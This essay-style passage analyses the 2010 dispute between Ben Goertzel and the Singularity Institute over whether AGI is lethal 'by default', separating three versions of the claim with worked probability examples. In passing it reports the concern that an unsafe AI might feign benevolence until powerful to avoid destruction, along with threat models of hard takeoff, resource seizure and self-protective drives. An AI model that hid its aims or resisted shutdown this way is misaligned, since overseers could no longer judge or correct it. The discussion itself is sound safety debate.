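# Three versions of the Singularity Institute's claim that unfriendly AGI is the default

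## The Singularity Institute, Friendly AI and Goertzel's 2010 objection

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) was a small American non-profit known for its work on the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. By about 2010, many who followed its work took it to hold that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to learn and reason across most domains at human level or above, would by default be fatal to humanity. On 29 October 2010 Ben Goertzel, who was working to build AGI and also advised SIAI, published an essay against that view, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. He and the institute's supporters argued about it for years, often with different claims in mind. The difference was easy to miss because "by default" can describe an AGI that somebody picks blindly from everything possible, builds carelessly, or builds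 with care but without a proof that it is safe.

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded SIAI in 2000, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* entry. Singularity University, a separate organisation, acquired SIAI's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, in December 2012, and SIAI agreed to rename itself so that people would stop confusing the two. It announced its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on 30 January 2013 (MIRI, 2013). Copies of SIAI's early papers now often carry the later name on the cover.

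SIAI's concern went back to the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine smart enough to make itself smarter would then find further improvements and soon leave human intelligence far behind. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a short statement of the institute's case, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) wrote that each improvement speeds up this process by making the AI better at finding the next one, but that the easy improvements come first, which slows it down. They expected the process to be fast, partly because by the time somebody writes the right software, there may be enough spare hardware to run many fast copies of it. A "hard takeoff" is a rise from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI that is too fast for people to correct their mistakes, and much of the later dispute depends on how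 likely one is.

The same authors did not see it as their job to predict whether the intelligence explosion would go well or badly, since there would be no point in trying to change an outcome that was already settled. This fits poorly with SIAI's reputation. In this 2010 statement, the institute held that a broad range of AI designs could cause human extinction, but it did not assign a probability to that outcome.

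### Friendly and unfriendly AI

"Friendly AI", with a capital F, is SIAI's term, and its meaning shifted a little over the decade. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a design document of nearly book length, Yudkowsky (2001) defined it by outward behaviour, as the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in any AI advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition did not specify how the AI should work internally. Copying human instincts for friendship was one conceivable method, but the term did not imply it. Yudkowsky argued that a designer could not rely on the AI remaining unintelligent or believing false things, because this might work well for a while but would fail completely in the long run. The designer should also assume that nobody could control the AI by force.

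He admitted he had not settled exactly what counts as friendly. His usual quick summary included an end to involuntary pain, death, coercion and stupidity. He said this summary would make sense to other humans but not to a young AI.

By 2010 the definition had shifted to the AI's internal motivations. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote of AI with "benevolent motivations that are reliably stable under self-improvement". They used the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Nobody could tell from inspecting Deep Blue that it would win, but they might well find that it searched for winning positions rather than losing ones. Similarly, Yudkowsky and colleagues thought engineers might be able to give strong guarantees about what an AI is trying to do, even where they can give none about the outcome.

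The stability half of the definition matters because a self-improving AI may make a million successive changes to its own code and must avoid catastrophe in every one. The Singularity Institute was fairly hopeful about this. Gandhi would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people, because he does not want to kill people now. Most goals should survive self-modification for the same reason, provided that the AI can correctly foresee what each change will do to it. An AI with a bad goal would have just as much reason to keep it. The hard part is then to choose, out of all possible minds, one that prefers to be Friendly in the first place.

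Neither definition of Friendliness requires proof, yet Goertzel treated "Friendly AI" as SIAI's term for something very close to "provably non-dangerous AGI". All the talk of guarantees gave him some grounds for this, but a machine can have benevolent and stable motives without anyone having proved that it does.

An unfriendly AI is any powerful AI that lacks such motives, whether or not it is hostile. The 2001 document includes the villains of *The Matrix* and *Terminator 2* as obvious cases, but its more telling example is a machine asked to settle the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in number theory. Without any hostility toward humans, the machine converts the whole solar system into computing equipment for the task and exterminates humanity in the process.

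Yudkowsky and colleagues gave this point its own heading, "Indifference, Not Malice". They dismissed the robot rebellion, in which machines come to resent their low status, as science fiction, arguing that such resentment is a primate trait that an AI would not spontaneously develop. They saw the real danger as competition for resources. People need energy and materials that an AI might use for other purposes, and they would be unlikely to survive if it harvested all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy. Yudkowsky and colleagues also warned that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it was powerful, because being destroyed would keep it from reaching its goal. This matters for any plan to build AGI first and then judge its character by watching it.

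So "unfriendly" is a much broader term than "hostile". A builder can be quite sure that a machine doesn't hate people and still have made an unfriendly one. The claim that indifference in a powerful machine is as deadly as malice needs a separate argument.

### Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Goertzel

Yudkowsky supplied most of SIAI's arguments. Cato Unbound's short biography, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, lists him as a research fellow at the institute, working on Friendly AI and on AI that improves itself. Besides the 2001 document, he wrote a chapter on AI for the academic volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008) and hundreds of blog posts. Many of the posts appeared on LessWrong, a group blog on rationality with close ties to SIAI. They caused some trouble in the debate because his readers tended to refer critics to all of them.

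Steve Omohundro, an independent researcher, spoke on self-improving AI at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco in September 2007, then wrote up his argument for AGI-08, the first conference on artificial general intelligence. In that paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, among other things. He called these tendencies drives and defined them as present "unless explicitly counteracted". SIAI's 2010 statement cites him for its point about scarce resources, so an important part of the institute's case came from someone outside its staff and was subject to that qualification.

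Goertzel wanted to build AGI. UMBC ebiquity's *Ben Goertzel*, a profile from those years, describes him as chief executive and chief scientist of Novamente, a company that worked on intelligent characters for online games and virtual worlds. He had also started OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, and by his own account had been refining the design behind it since about 1996.

Goertzel's ties with SIAI were old and fairly complicated. *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) opened with a comment from him calling it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. In the first footnote to the draft of his chapter on AI risk, Yudkowsky (2006) thanks Goertzel, along with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson, for comments and criticism. Goertzel also chaired the programme committee of AGI-08 and, with Pei Wang and Stan Franklin, co-edited the proceedings, which included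 Omohundro's paper.

In 2008 SIAI and Novamente jointly provided the seed funding for OpenCog. The money paid a couple of programmers to extract code from Novamente's proprietary system and turn it into a first open version. Goertzel became SIAI's Director of Research at this time, though he explained that he never directed any research there apart from OpenCog. The connection weakened when Michael Vassar took over the leadership from Tyler Emerson; Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates Vassar's presidency from 2009. SIAI decided that OpenCog no longer fell within its focus, and after some delay Goertzel gave up the title and stayed on as an adviser.

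None of this convinced Goertzel. He and Yudkowsky had debated these questions many times on mailing lists, a few times in person, and once on a panel at an AGI workshop in 2006. In 2010 he wrote that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had published on the subject and had still not seen a clear logical argument for the Scary Idea. Either the argument was missing, or it was too scattered for a well-read and fairly friendly critic to piece together, or he was looking for an argument for a conclusion that SIAI's texts did not quite draw.

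### The comments that prompted the essay

The quarrel began with an appeal for funds. On 10 October 2010, in *What Would It Take to Move Rapidly Toward Beneficial Human-Level AGI?*, Goertzel (2010) estimated that pursuing his design at full speed would take 33 people and about $5 million a year, or $25 million over five years. The goal was an "AGI toddler", a system with roughly the abilities of a small child, which his team could then teach and study.

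Several readers hoped Goertzel would not get the money. One anonymous commenter was glad he lacked the funds, since the Friendly AI problem was unsolved. Another wrote that the builders of AGI had to get it "exactly right for the very first time" or the future was lost, and that pressing ahead with whatever works was practically guaranteed to end in catastrophe. Goertzel asked for a link to a solid argument. The answer cited mainly Yudkowsky's post *Value is Fragile*, on how much can go wrong if an AI receives only part of human morality, and the chance of a hard takeoff. Goertzel took the post to be about minds drawn at random, and replied that nobody builds an AGI that way.

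A commenter with the username nick012000 then argued that even if Goertzel were 99.9 per cent sure that he was right and Yudkowsky wrong, there would remain a one in a thousand chance that six billion people die, or six million expected deaths. The commenter concluded that going ahead was the moral equivalent of committing the Holocaust. An OpenCog developer answered that some 50 million people die every year anyway, and that by the same calculation an AI able to prevent even half of those deaths would save more people than it would be expected to kill.

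The calculation does not support the comment about getting things exactly right. That commenter thought disaster nearly certain, but the calculation holds even if disaster is very unlikely, because so many lives are at stake. Goertzel noticed this shift and said that his arguments with SIAI people always ended this way. They began by claiming that an AGI without some guarantee of Friendliness was almost sure to kill everyone, and when he pressed them, they fell back on saying that he could not be sure it wouldn't. He readily accepted the second claim, and thought it was also true of many other technologies and a reason to weigh risks against benefits.

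It is less clear whom Goertzel was answering. The commenters were mostly anonymous, and he conceded that the one who brought up the Holocaust probably had no direct link with SIAI. But he recalled hearing the "exactly right" version from some SIAI people before. He also mentioned that Anna Salamon, who worked at the institute, had made a similar point as a guest speaker in an online class he taught with his father, and he found her version less exaggerated and more reasonable.

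Over the following weeks, more people wrote to Goertzel privately, some to make similar accusations and others to ask for his considered view of SIAI's position. He responded with the essay of 29 October, in which he agreed that AGI could, at worst, wipe out humanity. He objected to the claim that this outcome is highly likely unless somebody first proves the machine safe.

### The main texts, 2001 to 2012

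- June 2001: Yudkowsky, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the first full account of what Friendliness means and how to design for it.
- August 2006: Yudkowsky, draft of "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", the chapter published in 2008.
- September 2007: Omohundro, "The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence", his talk at the Singularity Summit.
- February 2008: Omohundro, *The Basic AI Drives*, in the AGI-08 proceedings.
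- January 2009: Yudkowsky, *Value is Fragile*, the blog post to which Goertzel's commenters sent him.
- 2010: Yudkowsky and colleagues, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, SIAI's short official case.
- 10 October 2010: Goertzel, the funding post and the comments beneath it.
- 29 October 2010: Goertzel, the essay on the Scary Idea.
- January 2012: Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, the start of a written exchange between SIAI's new executive director and its old critic.

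In the October essay Goertzel set out SIAI's reasoning in his own words, and stressed that he was not quoting any particular thinker. He was therefore attacking a reconstruction, pieced together from years of conversation and reading and from two weeks of angry comments. Judging who had the better argument first requires identifying which claim SIAI was defending and which one Goertzel was attacking.

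## Three different claims and what follows from what

In the LessWrong discussion of Goertzel's essay, one reader complained that it was unclear what Yudkowsky meant by calling the bad outcome "the default case." Another reader answered that the default is whatever will probably happen if nobody takes specific steps to avoid it, and gave the example that anyone who knocks down a beehive will probably get stung unless they put on a beekeeper's suit first.

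That is a sensible definition, but it doesn't specify which steps are enough. A beekeeper's suit protects its wearer without a proof about how bees behave. If ordinary competent work on an AGI's goals protects people about as well, "unfriendly by default" is a warning to careless builders. If only a proof protects them, it is a warning to almost anyone who might build an AGI, including Goertzel.

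### The three claims

The random-design claim is that an AGI picked at random from all possible designs would almost certainly be lethal to humans. The claim is about the possible designs, so its truth doesn't depend on whether anyone ever builds an AGI.

The careless-builder claim is that real projects would probably produce a lethal AGI if they didn't work deliberately and competently on its goals. Omohundro (2008) used similar wording at the start of *The Basic AI Drives*, arguing that a chess-playing robot would be dangerous "unless it is designed very carefully". In his chapter on AI risk, Yudkowsky imagined such builders piling up algorithms that happen to work, without deeply understanding the combined system, and still expecting it to be friendly. He added that not knowing how to build a friendly AI is not deadly in itself if the builders know that they don't know, but that wrongly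 believing they have succeeded is dangerous.

Because of the word "competent", a team that works sincerely on its machine's goals for years, but with a bad theory, still counts as careless. But someone has to judge competence before the outcome is known. Otherwise a defender could call every project that ended badly incompetent, and the claim could never be shown to be wrong.

The no-proof claim is that any AGI built without a proof of friendliness is highly likely to end humanity, however careful its builders. Goertzel complained that people rarely explained what "provably" meant, but the claim clearly implies that anyone who goes ahead without a proof risks causing the disaster.

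| | Random-design claim | Careless-builder claim | No-proof claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which AGIs | One drawn blindly from all possible designs | Any built without deliberate, competent work on its goals | Any built without a proof of friendliness |
| How likely the harm is | Almost certain | More likely than not | Highly likely |
| What the harm is | Human extinction | Human extinction | Human extinction |
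| What would prevent it | A way of choosing that favours safe designs | Competent work on the goals, with or without a proof | A proof, or not building AGI |

### Extinction and a worthless future

Although all three claims are about extinction, SIAI's arguments were often about a different harm, a future that contains little or nothing of value. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote in their 2010 statement that the values of future intelligences, and so of future civilisations, are at stake. Those values could be lost even if humanity survived. In their example, an AI programmed with the explicit moral values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery.

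It is also conceivable that humanity could go extinct without the future being worthless. One LessWrong commenter was not particularly attached to a human future, and was willing to create an AGI that destroyed everybody, including the commenter, provided that it surpassed humanity. Goertzel had some sympathy with moving beyond the human. He hoped to become a "transhuman superbeing" himself, but wanted anyone who preferred to stay human to be free to do so, which is probably why he wrote of an *involuntary* end to the human race.

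Yudkowsky's thesis that value is fragile holds that losing even one part of human values could ruin the future. This supports the claim that the future will be worthless more directly than the claim that humans will go extinct. Another commenter saw "a lot of wiggle room" between an AI that fails to optimise for human values and one that wipes people out. Getting from the first to the second requires a further premise, such as that the AI will want the energy and materials people need to live.

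### Goertzel's wordings

Goertzel knew that people had put the Scary Idea in many different ways. He offered his own wording as approximate, and he used several versions of it. In his essay as published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he first wrote that if he "or anybody else actively trying to build advanced AGI succeeds", they are highly likely to end the human race. Taken literally, this means that a team with a perfect proof of friendliness would be as dangerous as a team without one, which nobody at SIAI believed.

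A little later he added the exception, saying that progress toward advanced AGI without a design for "provably non-dangerous AGI" was highly likely to end humanity. This is close to the no-proof claim, but "progress" describes a field, so the sentence could be a forecast of where AGI research as a whole will lead. Such a forecast could be right even if most individual projects would do no harm.

The stated probability also varied. When discussing whether provable safety was feasible, he described an AGI without it as "almost sure to kill us all". Elsewhere he objected to telling researchers that they are "bound to kill everybody" if they succeed. Someone who put the risk at 90 per cent could accept "highly likely", hesitate over "almost sure" and reject "bound to".

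The argument Goertzel reconstructed for SIAI supports less than any of these claims. Two of its premises are that a hard takeoff is "fairly likely" once AGI reaches a certain level, and that a takeoff from a design that is not provably Friendly is "highly likely" to produce a machine with no respect for people's right to exist. If "fairly likely" means 70 per cent and "highly likely" means 90 per cent, the chance of both is 63 per cent, which makes disaster probable but not highly likely. An AGI might also kill everyone without a hard takeoff, which would raise the figure, but Goertzel's reconstruction does not include that possibility.

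### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that only 10 of 1,000,000 possible AGI designs are safe and the rest are lethal. Someone who picks a design at random will get a lethal one 99.999 per cent of the time, so the random-design claim is true in this case.

Real builders look for designs that they understand and that seem likely to do something useful, rather than picking blindly. Suppose this gives them a shortlist of 20, with 8 of the safe designs and 12 lethal ones. If they do no work on the machine's goals and build any one of the 20, they have a 60 per cent chance of building a lethal design, so the careless-builder claim is also true.

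A careful team tests all 20 designs first. Its tests catch 9 of the 12 lethal designs and reject none of the safe ones, which leaves 11 designs, 3 of them lethal. The team has no proof about any of the 11. If it builds one, the chance of a lethal result is 3 in 11, or about 27 per cent. That is an appalling risk to take with everybody's life, but a lethal result isn't "highly likely", so the no-proof claim is false.

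Once the builders have their shortlist, the risk depends on how many of the 20 designs are safe and how good the tests are, not on the other 999,980 designs. If only 1 design on the shortlist were safe and the tests again caught three-quarters of the lethal ones, about 6 designs would remain, 5 of them lethal. A careful team would still build a lethal one about 83 per cent of the time, and the no-proof claim would be true. The tests might also be much worse than in the original example. Yudkowsky and colleagues expected many dangerous designs to look safe at first. If all 12 lethal designs in that example passed, careful builders would face the same 60 per cent risk as careless ones.

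Testing could even add to the danger, because a machine capable of a hard takeoff might take off during the test, as several people in the LessWrong discussion pointed out. If each of the 12 lethal designs has a 10 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is about 72 per cent. The careless team would be safer because it runs only one design. Goertzel's answer was to start with systems too weak to take off. He thought a hard takeoff very unlikely until an AGI had very obviously shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human. The risk of his plan depends more on whether he was right about this than on anything about the full set of possible designs.

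### What follows from what

The random-design claim does not imply the no-proof claim, because in the example the first is true and the second is false. It does not imply the careless-builder claim either. If the builders' shortlist had 15 designs, including all 10 safe ones, a careless pick would be lethal only one time in three.

A claim about random designs supports a claim about real projects only if builders' methods are little better than chance at finding safe designs. One LessWrong commenter came close to stating this premise. The commenter did not think Goertzel could really believe that researchers would unconsciously keep to the safe areas of mind design space, the set of all possible minds, and thought that without that luck, some version of SIAI's conclusion about unproven AGI followed.

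Yudkowsky himself described a third possibility besides luck and proof. Civil engineers cannot tell whether an arbitrary structure will hold a 30-ton vehicle, but they can design a particular bridge that they know will hold one, and they add a safety margin. He contrasted them with alchemists, who expected their recipes to produce gold without knowing why they should. The premise is reasonable if AGI builders are like the alchemists but poor if they are like the engineers, and counting possible minds does not show which they are.

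Claims about real projects also don't imply anything about random designs. Half of all possible designs could be safe, and builders' favorite methods could still lead them to the other half. Yudkowsky and colleagues gave evolution as one such method, because AIs that develop under evolutionary pressure would come to value their own reproduction and would rather spend resources on that than on supporting humans. If most builders relied on evolution and only a proof could correct for it, the careless-builder and no-proof claims could both be true even if the random-design claim were false.

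The no-proof claim implies the careless-builder claim if it holds for every unproven project. A careless team won't have a proof, because nobody proves a machine friendly by accident, so its AGI is highly likely to be lethal. The implication fails if the no-proof claim is only true on average. Suppose 95 of 100 unproven projects are careful, but test so many dangerous designs that each project has a 95 per cent chance of a fatal takeoff. The other 5 are careless, but run only one design each and have a 40 per cent chance. The average risk is about 92 per cent, yet a careless project would probably not cause a fatal takeoff.

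In a more ordinary world, 95 of the 100 projects are careless and each have a 95 per cent chance of being fatal, while the 5 careful ones each have a 20 per cent chance. The average is still about 91 per cent. A critic could truthfully tell the careful builders that unproven AGI projects are highly likely to be fatal, but they would learn almost nothing about their own projects.

### One project and humanity's course

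Small risks add up when many people take them. Suppose that 20 projects each have an independent 10 per cent chance of ending humanity, and that one project's success doesn't stop the others. The chance that humanity survives all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent, so the total risk is about 88 per cent. Each team could correctly say that its own AGI would probably be harmless. The no-proof claim would be false of every project, but Goertzel's sentence about progress without a provably safe design would be more or less true.

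The 88 per cent figure depends heavily on the assumption that no success stops later projects. If the first AGI that turns out well prevents anyone from building another, the total risk is only the first project's 10 per cent. If each success has an even chance of doing so, the total is about 18 per cent. The figure also falls if the projects are not independent. If all twenty teams rely on the same theory and succeed or fail together, their joint risk is 10 per cent.

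People in the LessWrong discussion sometimes compared the overall risk from AGI with the risk if AGI is built. One commenter cited a poll at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, which had put the existential risk from machine intelligence at 5 per cent, and thought that a 2005 remark by Yudkowsky looked highly overconfident beside it. Another replied that the 5 per cent was the chance that somebody creates an AI *and* it is unfriendly, whereas Yudkowsky was talking about the chance that an AI would be unfriendly *if* Goertzel's company, Novamente, finished first. The two estimates can differ enormously and still be consistent. If an AGI has a 90 per cent chance of being fatal but only a one in 18 chance of ever being built, the overall risk is 5 per cent.

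Goertzel saw a real risk that "nasty people" would take early AGIs and misuse them, or would hastily build a superhuman AGI that then did harm of its own accord, but he called this different from the Scary Idea. A commenter doubted that it was, because once AGI is within reach, at least one idiot will always go ahead, and one is enough. Someone else replied with a comparison to nuclear physics: if the fear is that people will use nuclear weapons, the remedy is to control who has them, but if the fear is that any nuclear reaction will set fire to the atmosphere, nobody must ever start one.

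The reply is right that these call for different remedies. Goertzel could consistently think humanity's overall risk was high and keep building if he expected his own work to reduce that risk. He did suspect that advanced AGI was humanity's best hope of surviving the century. A more cautious builder faces a related problem. Another commenter described it as a U-shaped curve, where too little rigour leads to disaster and too much lets a less rigorous team finish first.

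### The careful but unproven AGI

Only the no-proof claim applies to an AGI whose builders worked competently on its goals and tested it, but have no proof that it is safe. The other two claims don't apply because the AGI was neither drawn at random nor built carelessly. Goertzel wanted to build this kind of AGI. He proposed to start with artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, video game characters and robot servants, and to study their ethics along with their intelligence until a solid theory emerged. Humanity would then decide together whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or create an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technologies.

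One LessWrong commenter saw degrees of care as a continuous spectrum, from building an AI and hoping for the best to waiting for a formal proof. This commenter doubted that a complete proof was feasible but wanted builders to move in that direction. Another reader stated the strongest form of the no-proof position, in which the target is so small that anything short of a proof leaves roughly no chance of a good outcome. If that is correct, builders gain almost nothing by moving toward a proof until they have one. The two commenters' disagreement depends on the size of the target, and neither offered evidence about it.

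Goertzel denied that anyone had shown disaster to be highly likely, which is a weaker claim than saying it is unlikely. He did not claim that careful work would make an AGI safe. He wrote that he had no strong sense of how likely a hard takeoff was to turn out well if it started from an "apparently but not provably human-friendly AGI", and he expected experiments on early systems to show what that likelihood depended on.

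His critics could also give up the no-proof claim and still want him to stop, because even a small risk is enough for the argument from expected deaths, which he had already met under his funding post. That argument assumes that stopping would make people safer. One LessWrong commenter doubted this, because if one team stops to be careful, another may build the first AGI instead.

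## The claim that a randomly chosen AGI would be lethal

Goertzel's reconstruction of the Scary Idea starts with the claim that a mind chosen at random from the space of all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans. More likely, it would ignore people altogether and be willing to use their molecules for something else.

The full argument is that possible minds vary enormously, and human survival is only one of countless things a mind could value, so few minds would value it. Omohundro argued that nearly any goal is easier to reach with more matter and energy, so a powerful mind that didn't value human survival would still have uses for the matter and energy people need to live. A randomly chosen AGI would therefore almost certainly be lethal.

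### How much minds can differ

In the 2006 draft of his chapter on AI risk, Yudkowsky discussed the variety of minds by explaining why human minds are so alike. Suppose a complex adaptation needs ten genes, and half the population carries each of them. Only about one organism in 1,024 will have all ten. The adaptation would almost never work, so natural selection would barely favour any of its parts. A sexually reproducing species can therefore evolve complex machinery only if practically every member has it. People differ in the details, but their brains have the same basic parts.

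AI designs have no common gene pool to keep them similar. Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine a map of mind design space, with every human who ever lived inside one tiny circle. His later blog post *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008) shows humans as a dot inside a region of "transhuman" minds, which may be much smarter than humans but are still people in some sense. Around that is a region of "posthuman" minds that transhumans might grow into, and the rest of the map contains all other possible minds. He wrote in both texts that two AI designs might be less similar to each other than a person is to a petunia.

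The claim is hard to dispute as a statement about possible minds. It is less clear that the AIs people build will be spread across the whole space of possible minds. In a summary of *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope expects them to occupy only a small part of that space, much as humans do, because machine learning systems differ mainly in their training data and much less in their basic design. Pope and Yudkowsky could both be right, since the space could be very large even if the AIs people build occupy little of it.

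### What the map was for

Yudkowsky drew the map to discourage anthropomorphism, the habit of expecting human traits in nonhuman things. One of his examples was the old science fiction magazine cover on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist probably never considered what a giant insect would find attractive. He also described an experiment by the psychologists Barrett and Keil, whose subjects firmly believed that God could be in many places at once but retold stories as if God were in one place at a time. Another group made the same mistake, though less often, when the stories were about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer with sensors covering every square centimetre of the earth.

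The stated moral of the 2008 post is to "resist the temptation to generalize over all of mind design space." Yudkowsky supported it by considering only the minds that can be described in a trillion bits. Each bit is either 0 or 1, so there are two to the trillionth power possible descriptions, a number with about 300 billion digits. A statement that all of these minds have some property is false if even one lacks it, so it has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, while a statement that at least one mind has the property has the same number of chances to be true.

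Counting the cases doesn't show how likely each one is, so these are not chances in the usual sense. Some statements are true of every mind in the set by logic, however many there are. For example, none of them needs more than a trillion bits to describe. Yudkowsky seems to have allowed for this, since he wrote only that some mind has "almost any" logically consistent property. His number is best understood as a warning that a claim about all minds needs a reason that covers every one of them, and that imagining oneself in the machine's place is not such a reason.

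The warning rules out both "every AGI would kill us" and "no truly intelligent machine would kill us". But it doesn't rule out the random-design claim, which is about a proportion. If 99.9 per cent of possible AGIs were lethal, some would be safe, but one chosen at random would still almost certainly kill us.

SIAI's circle disagreed about whether the warning also covers claims about proportions. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, a later restatement, allows claims about what *most* minds are like, and adds that if most have an unwelcome property, one can look for a special design that lacks it. LessWrong wiki's *Giant cheesecake fallacy* is much stricter, holding that the design space is too large for anyone to make any general statement about AIs. Yudkowsky's chapter is nearer to the strict version, since he advised against quantifying over all possible minds, and "most" is a quantifier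 in logic. He also cited Rice's 1953 theorem as a technical reason for caution. It shows that no general method can determine what an arbitrary program computes, even whether it multiplies two numbers. Engineers can still build chips that multiply because they choose designs they understand.

### Intelligence and empathy

Goertzel objected mainly to other parts of the Scary Idea. He called the premise about random minds "reasonably plausible", though he was far from convinced of it. In the IEET version of his essay, he doubted it because he thought a mind with enough real-world intelligence might tend to develop a sense of connectedness with the universe, which would make it reluctant to crush other sentient beings. He said he was not very certain of this, or of the opposite.

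The usual answer is that mind design space contains every combination of intelligence and empathy, including brilliant minds with no empathy at all. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar point in 2012 with his "orthogonality thesis", that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, so it could refute a claim that intelligence *guarantees* empathy. Goertzel said only that intelligence "tends" to produce empathy, which is a claim about what is usual. Suppose that 95 of every 100 highly intelligent minds are kind and the other five are utterly callous. Both kinds of mind exist, so the orthogonality thesis is true, but Goertzel is also right and the random-design claim is false.

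Still, Goertzel offered very little evidence for the tendency. His suggestion also resembles a mistake that Yudkowsky had described. When someone points out that an alien insect would prefer other insects, the magazine artist replies that any sufficiently advanced insect would see that soft skin is nicer. Yudkowsky called this a fallacy at one remove, because it presents a human preference as something that any reasoner would discover. A sense of connectedness with the universe may well be another such human ideal, or it may be a real effect of understanding the world. Neither man had a way to find out in 2010.

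The two also had different sets of AGIs in mind, at least sometimes. An AGI that grows up among people, as Goertzel wanted his artificial toddlers to, could acquire something like empathy from its teachers even if most possible minds never would. That would be a good reason to trust his plan somewhat more, but it doesn't affect whether a randomly chosen AGI would be lethal.

### The Giant Cheesecake Fallacy

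The remaining step is to show that a powerful mind that places no value on people would kill them. One careless way to take this step is what Yudkowsky called the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy, which is to infer what a machine will do directly from what it could do. In his example, someone reasons that a bigger intelligence can bake a bigger cheesecake, that a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, and that the future will therefore be full of giant cheesecakes. This reasoning leaves out any reason to think that the superintelligence *wants* to bake them.

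Yudkowsky's first serious example of the fallacy is the argument that a sufficiently powerful AI could overcome all human resistance and wipe out humanity, so we should not build AI. Many people would have taken this for his own position. He inserted the hidden premise in brackets: "And the AI would decide to do so." He did the same to the argument that AI could develop medical technology and save millions of lives, so we should build it. Goertzel came close to this second argument in 2010, when he joked that people who held back beneficial AGI were killing his grandmother, reasoning that advanced AGI could surely cure diseases.

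Yudkowsky called these arguments fallacious when they appear "without supporting argument", so an argument that explains the AI's motive is not fallacious in this way. The argument about random minds offers the usefulness of resources as a motive. It therefore depends far more on Omohundro's work than on the size of mind design space. Without a reason to expect that most goals lead to a demand for resources, a random mind that cares nothing for people could just as well do arithmetic and harm no one.

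### How far the texts support the attribution

Yudkowsky's two main texts on mind design space do not claim that a randomly chosen AGI would be lethal. He wrote in the chapter that the task is to choose and create one particular powerful process that people can justifiably say will have good effects, not to predict what an arbitrary AI design would do. On this account, a sensible builder would avoid picking a design at random, so the odds that such a design would be lethal hardly matter.

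In the same passage, though, Yudkowsky strongly urged readers not to invent reasons why a "fully generic optimization process" would be friendly. By "optimization process" he meant anything that reliably hits small targets in a large space of possibilities. His example was natural selection, which does not hate anybody but won't leave anybody alone either. A reader could easily conclude that a random AGI would be dangerous, and Yudkowsky probably believed it.

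Yudkowsky put the claim more clearly in May 2013, in a statement that Gyges quotes in *Counting Arguments and AI*, an essay against this whole style of reasoning. He said that a superintelligence with a randomly generated utility function (a random rule for ranking outcomes) "would not do anything we see as worthwhile with the galaxy", because it would be unlikely to hit by accident on a wish for a diverse civilisation of beings with interesting lives. This is very nearly the random-design claim, although it describes the harm as a worthless galaxy and leaves the reader to infer human extinction. Goertzel could not have known of this statement in 2010. He was right that a premise about random minds was part of the reasoning around SIAI, and he listed it as only one ingredient among several. It would be wrong to present that premise as Yudkowsky's conclusion, or to cite the 2008 post as his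 argument for it.

### Random according to which distribution

A random draw needs a probability distribution, a rule that gives each outcome its likelihood. The rule is obvious for a die but not for minds, and different rules can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a randomly chosen AGI would be lethal.

The chance that a randomly chosen AGI would be lethal depends on how it is chosen. Suppose that only ten AGI designs are possible, two safe and eight lethal. If each design is equally likely to be chosen, the chance of a lethal AGI is 80 per cent. Now suppose that someone instead writes the program by tossing a coin for each bit, and stops as soon as the bits spell out a complete design. One safe design has a one-bit code, so it comes up half the time. The other has a two-bit code and comes up a quarter of the time. The eight lethal designs have five-bit codes, so each comes up one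 time in 32, and the chance of a lethal AGI is 25 per cent.

The coin can also make a lethal AGI more likely. If two lethal designs had the short codes and eight safe ones had the long codes, the chance of a lethal AGI would be 20 per cent with the slips of paper and 75 per cent with the coin.

The coin tosses follow a standard rule in the theory of learning, which gives a program of *n* bits a weight of 2^-n. Gyges cites this rule against Yudkowsky because it gives simple programs most of the weight, however large the space is. This is correct, but simple programs aren't necessarily safe. A machine that makes as many paperclips as possible takes far fewer words to describe than one that pursues what people want. But if a machine has already learned much from human writing, a short addition might point it toward human values. The rule could therefore favour either side, depending on what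 the machine starts with.

Giving every design an equal chance has its own problems, even though it looks neutral. If programs can be of any length, there are infinitely many, and they can't all have the same probability, because the total would be either zero or more than 1. Yudkowsky's limit of a trillion bits solves this, but about half of all the descriptions within the limit use the full trillion bits, so a random choice would nearly always produce something about as long as the limit allows. A programmer can also write one mind in many ways by adding lines of code that do nothing. That mind is therefore more likely to be chosen if we count programs than if we count distinct behaviours.

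A defender of the random-design claim could fairly reply that safe minds may be so rare and particular that a random draw would be lethal under any distribution that does not already favour them. If so, the important question about a real project is whether its methods favour safe minds, and the argument no longer relies on a random draw.

### Whether building an AGI resembles a draw

The rarity of safe minds does not show that people can't build one, and Yudkowsky's chapter contains an excellent argument for why. Only an infinitesimal fraction of the ways to arrange the atoms in a Toyota Corolla make a working car, and anyone assembling molecules at random would need many times the age of the universe to hit on one. Toyota can still make Corollas because its designers aim for a working car instead of choosing arrangements at random.

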